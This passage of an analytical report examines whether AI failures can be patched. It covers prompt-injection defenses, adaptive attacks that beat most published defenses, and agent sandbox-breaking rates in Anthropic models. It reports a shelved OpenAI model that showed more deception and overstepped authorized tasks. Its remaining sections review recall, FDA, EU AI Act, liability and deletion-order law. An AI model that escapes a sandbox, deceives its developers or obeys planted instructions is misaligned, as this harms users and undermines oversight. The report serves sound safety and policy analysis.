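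OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Continuously Hardening ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which is about its web browser with a built-in agent. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, then trained the agent against the attacks that model found. OpenAI expects to repeat this cycle indefinitely.

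Both are informed judgments about a design, and neither proves that every setting of the parameters must fail. The architecture doesn't enforce a boundary, so it can't guarantee good behavior, but this doesn't determine how often a well-trained model will fail.

Patches have greatly reduced the failure in developers' own tests. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic ran 123 test cases on an agent that operates a web browser. Attacks succeeded in 23.6 percent of cases without new defenses and 11.2 percent with them. Three months later, in *Mitigating the Risk of Prompt Injections in Browser Use* (2025), the company reported a rate of about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with further safeguards. The tests differed, so the results don't form a single trend, but the later test used an attacker that adapted its attempts. Anthropic still described 1 percent as a meaningful risk.

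Even a low failure rate matters when attackers choose when and how often to try. If someone plants instructions in messages to 10,000 users and 1 percent of their AI agents obey, 100 people are affected. A random fault at the same rate would be less serious because it usually wouldn't do what an attacker wanted.

Defenses also tend to look better before anyone attacks them seriously. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Attacks tailored to each defense got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time. As with KataGo, a repair's performance against old attacks was a poor guide to its performance against new ones.

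If the missing boundary is the cause, changing the architecture should help. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested one such change. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The new design rotates this list by 90 degrees if the token belongs to data, so the same word takes a different form in data than in an instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, the modified models were better at separating instructions from data and resisting prompt injection on standard tests, even with no training aimed at such attacks, though they still failed in some cases.

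Even with a perfect boundary between data and instructions, an assistant would still need judgment, because people often want it to act on what it reads, for example by answering the questions in an email or following the steps in a manual. The text is then both data and a source of instructions, and the assistant has to decide which instructions the user would approve of. On this point OpenAI's comparison with scams fits better than the NCSC's comparison with databases, since human employees face the same problem and sometimes get it wrong.

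Developers can patch prompt injection well enough to make it rare in tests, but no patch has guaranteed protection against determined attackers. The shared design gives good reason to expect that more fine-tuning won't either.

### Limiting what the system may do

A developer can also accept that the model will sometimes obey the wrong instructions, and can limit the consequences. The NCSC recommends this approach, reasoning that ordinary software around the model can enforce rules that the model can only learn to follow most of the time.

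In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta advises developers to let an agent do at most two of three things in one session unless a person supervises: read material from strangers, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or send messages to the outside. An agent is most dangerous when it can do all three. For instance, an agent that reads incoming email and searches private files should not be able to send anything without approval.

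Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* with CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as an address, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each action against a security policy. For example, it can block a document in a private folder from being sent to an address found in a stranger's email.

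This protection doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack. On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The loss is modest, but the guarantees don't prevent planted text from making the second model extract a false price or write a misleading summary. Someone also has to write the policies, and if they require approval too often, users will learn to click "yes" without reading.

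Like Google's block on four words, these limits leave the failure in the model but prevent certain kinds of harm. Google removed the labels entirely, whereas an agent under CaMeL can still do most of its work. An evaluator should record such a measure as a change to the product, not as evidence that the model no longer obeys planted instructions, and should check that the measure covers every route to the harm.

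The limits also need rechecking whenever the product gains a new tool. A mail assistant that can only draft replies may be safe enough, but the same model poses a different risk once it can send them. The NCSC adds that if the remaining risk is unacceptable for a particular use, a language model may not be suitable for it.

### A sharp fall between versions

Failures in agents can also become much rarer from one version to the next. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent from everything outside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3 percent.

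A twelvefold reduction is strong evidence against the idea that capable agents must behave this way. The similar result for Opus 5.5 makes it less likely that the reduction was due to chance. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, so the behavior could have fallen by less in real use.

The remaining rate still matters for an agent that works all day. If each of 100 similar situations carried an independent 3.1 percent risk, the chance of at least one violation would be

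$$1-0.969^{100},$$

or about 96 percent. Real systems should have stronger walls than the test did, so the actual risk is probably lower. A developer can combine the better-behaved model with a sandbox that works, and then a violation requires both to fail.

The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent shows that Anthropic could reduce the failure, but not which repair reduced it. Two versions of a model can differ in their fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or pretraining. Calling the failure patchable would require knowing that the company hadn't changed the original training data or architecture.

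OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The company went straight to withdrawal on the ladder of repairs, deciding not to release the model. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

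A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, within about two months of the news. That would leave time for more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but probably not for pretraining a leading model from scratch. OpenAI may have patched GPT-6.1, or it may have been developing the later model in parallel, perhaps from a different base. We can't tell which from the release date alone.

To treat GPT-6.2 as evidence of a successful patch, an evaluator would need to know whether it shares a base model with GPT-6.1, what OpenAI changed in training, and how both models scored on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. GPT-6.1 never reached users, so the public incident record has no baseline for comparison.

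## How regulators and courts judge a repair

OpenAI doesn't have to tell the public whether it patched GPT-6.1 Astra or replaced it. Regulators and courts can sometimes compel a developer to hand over the test results, training records and internal messages that would answer such a question. But they rarely investigate whether a failure can be patched. A vehicle regulator needs to know whether a car is unreasonably dangerous, a court needs to know whether the developer owes someone money, and a privacy authority needs to know whether the developer had a right to its data. The law in each field determines who has to prove what, and how extensive a repair the regulator or court can order.

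### Vehicle recalls

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and the owners, and must remedy the defect for free. If the company denies the defect, NHTSA has to show that one exists. The company can argue that there is no defect or that the defect doesn't affect safety. If the agency still finds a defect, it must order a notice and a remedy, according to the statute on GovInfo.

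NHTSA can establish that a vehicle has a defect without knowing the cause. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about broken truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in ordinary use can establish a defect without any engineering explanation. The failures must also endanger people. In July 2026 the agency closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure doesn't establish whether Tesla had removed the behavior.

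The manufacturer also chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, under the provision on GovInfo. A repair can be anything from a larger warning message to a new driving system. If the repair is inadequate, the owner is due a replacement or a refund. If the company hasn't adequately repaired a car within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, that counts as initial evidence that it has taken too long, according to the 2015 edition of the statute from GPO. These fallbacks give NHTSA little leverage over Waymo, because Waymo owns its cars and any refund would go to Waymo itself.

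The agency has more control once it doubts a remedy. Under OpenJurist's *49 USC 30120*, it can hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has reasonably met its duties. If it decides the manufacturer has not, it must order specified action, which could in principle include a particular design change.

NHTSA can also demand more evidence than outsiders see. When it reviewed Tesla's Autopilot recall, it sent the company *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter with 17 requests. Tesla had to report the weekly distance driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and list every crash it knew of. The agency could use those figures to compare crash rates, which the public counts don't allow. For each part of the remedy, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had predicted what share of crashes the change would prevent, how it had calculated that share, and whether it had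 tested the design on human drivers. NHTSA also asked for internal messages about the recall. An incomplete answer could cost Tesla up to $27,168 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $136 million.

The letter also breaks down the 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip on a slippery road; and five followed an accidental override of the automatic steering. None of the recall's five parts dealt with grip, though Tesla had addressed skids on wet roads in a separate update. For accidental overrides, Tesla had supplied the optional setting, which NHTSA's testers found they could change while driving. Sorting the crashes this way shows which ones the remedy could have prevented, whereas the total alone would look like evidence against every part of it.

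State regulators can move faster because they control permits. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The department called the cars unsafe for public operation and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise announced a software recall two weeks later. The state had skipped lesser remedies and stopped driverless operation without first finding out whether such an update would work.

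### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

Before selling a medical device, its maker must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective or, in many cases, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A significant later change normally requires a new application, which is awkward for makers who want to retrain their AI software regularly.

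In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for details of the new data, the retraining procedure, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the way updates will reach users. The maker can release an update without another application if it stays within the plan and passes the tests. An update that goes beyond the plan may need its own review, and one that fails the tests can't be released under the plan.

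Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, was an early example of a device whose maker had included a plan for future modifications, and the FDA later singled it out for that reason. The software guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe until it captures a usable picture of the heart. In its main trial, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists judged nearly 99 percent of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

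A plan of this kind obliges the developer to define success before it sees any results, which is what an evaluator would want from any promised fix. But the FDA reviews the plan, not each update, so the maker could still pass a poor update by luck. Suppose a useless update has a 5 percent chance of passing and the maker tries ten independently. The probability that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{10},$$

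or about 40 percent. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require a record of all of them.

The plan also covers only changes that the maker foresaw, so a repair for a failure nobody expected may well fall outside it. Separately, if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the maker to stop distributing the device and, after giving the maker a chance to be heard, to recall it.

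### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI. Providers are developers and others who market a system under their own name. High-risk AI includes many systems for hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as safety components in regulated products. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities what it has done.

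These duties don't apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. It left the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 in place for provisions without a date of their own, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) explains, so the Act now takes effect in pieces:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
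| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall: high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Few if any providers can yet have a practical duty to make the reports in the second row, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The European Commission issued draft guidance on these reports in September 2025 but had not published a final version by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

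Once the reporting duty covers any systems, providers will generally have 15 days to report after learning of a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, they must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under *Article 73*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

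That last rule protects evidence that a quick patch can destroy. To find out why a chatbot failed, an evaluator needs the version that failed, including its parameters, standing instructions and filters. If the developer overwrites them, users may be safer, but nobody can test whether the fix addressed the cause. Saving a complete copy first would let the developer patch the system quickly and still preserve the evidence.

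The Act also gives the authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data where they need it. They can see the source code only if they need it for their assessment and other tests have proved insufficient.

### When a repair makes a new system

A deep repair can require a new legal assessment. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. It needs another after a substantial modification, according to the text of Article 43 reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. *Recital 128*, as published by the European Commission, gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so make it a new system in law. Changes that a system makes as it continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and had them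 assessed beforehand, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*. The FDA's change plans follow the same idea.

Repairs that don't change a system's architecture may also need a new assessment, since the patches in Chen and colleagues' study had side effects. A regulator that required a new assessment only for architectural changes would miss such damage.

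The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. A high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the provider can also keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For the rest, a provider that adds a filter may keep the exemption, while one that rebuilds the system to remove the same failure probably loses it. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to prefer the shallower repair, even if the technical evidence favors a deeper one. Other product safety laws still apply, but they may not require the same documentation or access to data.

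### A ban that depends on how a system was built

The new ban on sexual deepfakes comes closer than any other part of the Act to distinguishing patchable failures from built-in ones. A provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to produce such material. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a provider can also break it without that purpose if two conditions are met. The first is that the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. The second is that the provider lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report.

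A patch can therefore be enough, even if the model can still produce a deepfake, as long as the product reliably stops it from doing so. An authority would need to test the safeguards with new attacks to judge this. The reference to significant technical modification also raises the problem of tamper resistance. If someone can remove the safeguard from a downloaded model with a few minutes of fine-tuning, the provider and the authority may disagree about whether that counts as a significant modification.

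The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles most enforcement for chatbots and other systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus lets the office order access to a system and an explanation of it, inspect premises, require a company to keep relevant data, and bring in outside experts. The office can also make a company's promised repair legally binding. It can reopen the case if the promise was based on incomplete or incorrect information, or if the facts change materially. A company that ignores a binding commitment faces fines and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

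### Design defects in American courts

Product liability law deals with harm that has already happened. In many US states, a claimant who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is the test in the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of product liability law (1998). The alternative must be practical, and a court weighs its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness.

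Other states use different tests. In California, a claimant can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the product's design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court declined to require claimants to show an alternative design, though they can still offer one as evidence.

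In February 2024, Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company and others in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, claiming among other things that the app was defective. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to rule that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

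The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The ruling establishes only that such a claim can get past a motion to dismiss, and it doesn't bind other courts.

Under the Third Restatement's test, Garcia could have proposed several alternatives that didn't require changing the language model, such as checking ages, interrupting conversations about self-harm or keeping minors off the service. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which suggests that at least the last was feasible. Federal courts don't allow later safety measures as proof that a product was defective, because allowing them would discourage repairs. Courts can allow them as proof that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

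It would be harder to argue that the model itself needed different training. A claimant might need an expert to train or fine-tune a comparable model and show that it was both safer and still useful. Researchers' controlled experiments on small models would offer some support, but the company could reply that the results don't apply to a much larger one. Claimants can demand the company's internal test results before trial, and those may be more persuasive than any outside experiment.

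The legal test also gives developers a reason to describe the same failure differently to regulators and courts. A regulator is more likely to leave a product on the market if the developer says a cheap patch will fix the failure. In court, a cheap patch that would have worked before the injury is the alternative design the claimant needs, so the developer does better to argue that the failure was unavoidable. Evaluators should compare what a company has told each. The statements can be consistent if the patch became possible only after the injury, but the company should then be able to explain what changed.

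Courts in these cases mostly award damages. An award can make a redesign worthwhile, but it doesn't specify one, and the company may instead add a warning or withdraw the product.

### The EU's new liability directive

The EU is replacing its 1985 product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Products already on sale by then stay under the old rules. The directive expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

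A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to propose a different design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court considers whether the product can keep learning after its release.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on sale. The new rules remove that defense if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

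Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. This could affect a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and removes its safety training, perhaps without noticing. Courts will probably decide whether a particular round of fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification.

Developers hold most of the evidence, so the directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

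A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. A claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can then have the court presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and a developer with a complete record of its attempted repairs would be much better placed to do so than one that kept only the final test score.

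The presumptions determine who pays when evidence is missing, so an incident database shouldn't record a finding of defect based on them as proof that the architecture or training was at fault.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In a 2021 complaint, it alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, led users to believe it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, when for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and used some customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it offered to other businesses. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the improperly kept photos and any face recognition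 models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government had accused the companies of collecting children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

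On the ladder of repairs, these orders require at least retraining on other data, but nobody had to show that the models worked badly. In its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, by contrast, the FTC said that the company's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the models built from them and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. All three cases settled, so no court decided how far the FTC could go against a company that fought such an order.

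European privacy authorities have a wider choice of measures. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, issued an opinion on AI models trained on unlawfully processed personal data. According to the opinion, authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

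According to the opinion, unlawful training doesn't automatically make later use of the model unlawful. If the model is anonymous, EU data protection law doesn't apply to its later operation, as long as that operation involves no other personal data. The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence that people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from the model, including through ordinary questions. If the model isn't anonymous, a different company that deploys it should appropriately check whether the developer trained it lawfully. The national authority then decides case by case.

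Critics object that deleting a model is often disproportionate. A few thousand unlawful records may have had almost no effect on a model trained on trillions of words, and deletion would take the model away from users who did nothing wrong. It may also force a small company to close, though a large one can afford to retrain.

Defenders reply that a company would otherwise keep what it gained by breaking the law. Suppose the data makes a model worth $V$ to the company, the chance of being caught is $q$, and the fine is $F$. If a company that is caught can keep the model, breaking the law pays unless

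$$F>\frac{V}{q}.$$

If it loses the model's whole value, the condition becomes

$$F>\frac{V}{q}-V.$$

With a 20 percent chance of being caught, the fine needed to deter a company has to exceed five times the model's value if the company keeps the model, and four times if it must delete it. Deletion therefore deters as much as raising the fine by the model's value. A larger fine would deter equally well without destroying anything useful, but only if the regulator can impose one. The FTC generally can't seek civil penalties for a first violation of its general ban on deceptive practices, and the Everalbum settlement included none. That makes deletion easier to justify in the United States than in the EU, where privacy fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

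Milder remedies can also leave what a model learned in place. Erasing a dataset doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it, and a patch meant to make the model forget may only suppress what it learned. The developer could retrain without the data, and a regulator worried about users could let the old model run for a fixed time during retraining. But other models trained on the old one's output may have picked up some of its traits. An order covering every model developed "in part" with the data might apply to those models, but that is far from certain.

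### What frontier developers must report

Several US states now have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of these models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths that result from loss of control of a model, or from tampering with or theft of its parameters. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

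The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether internal use of the model was involved. It doesn't have to explain the cause, so a developer could comply without knowing whether the behavior came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a badly written instruction. This is understandable given the 15-day deadline, since tracing a failure can take months, but the law doesn't require a later report on the cause either.

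New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required a date, the reasons the event qualified and a short description. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The shorter deadline gives the state earlier warning but leaves even less time to find a cause.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, may eventually produce better evidence. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors can see training records and failed repairs, they could learn much more than a short incident report contains. But they might never ask why a model failed if they only check whether the company followed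 its own procedures.

The EU requires somewhat more. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the EU's equivalent of frontier models, must report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

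A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and most leading Western developers have signed, also calls for a root cause analysis. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer could supply all of this by reporting that a user worded a request in a way that got past a filter. The authorities would still not know why the model answered the request, or whether fine-tuning could change that.
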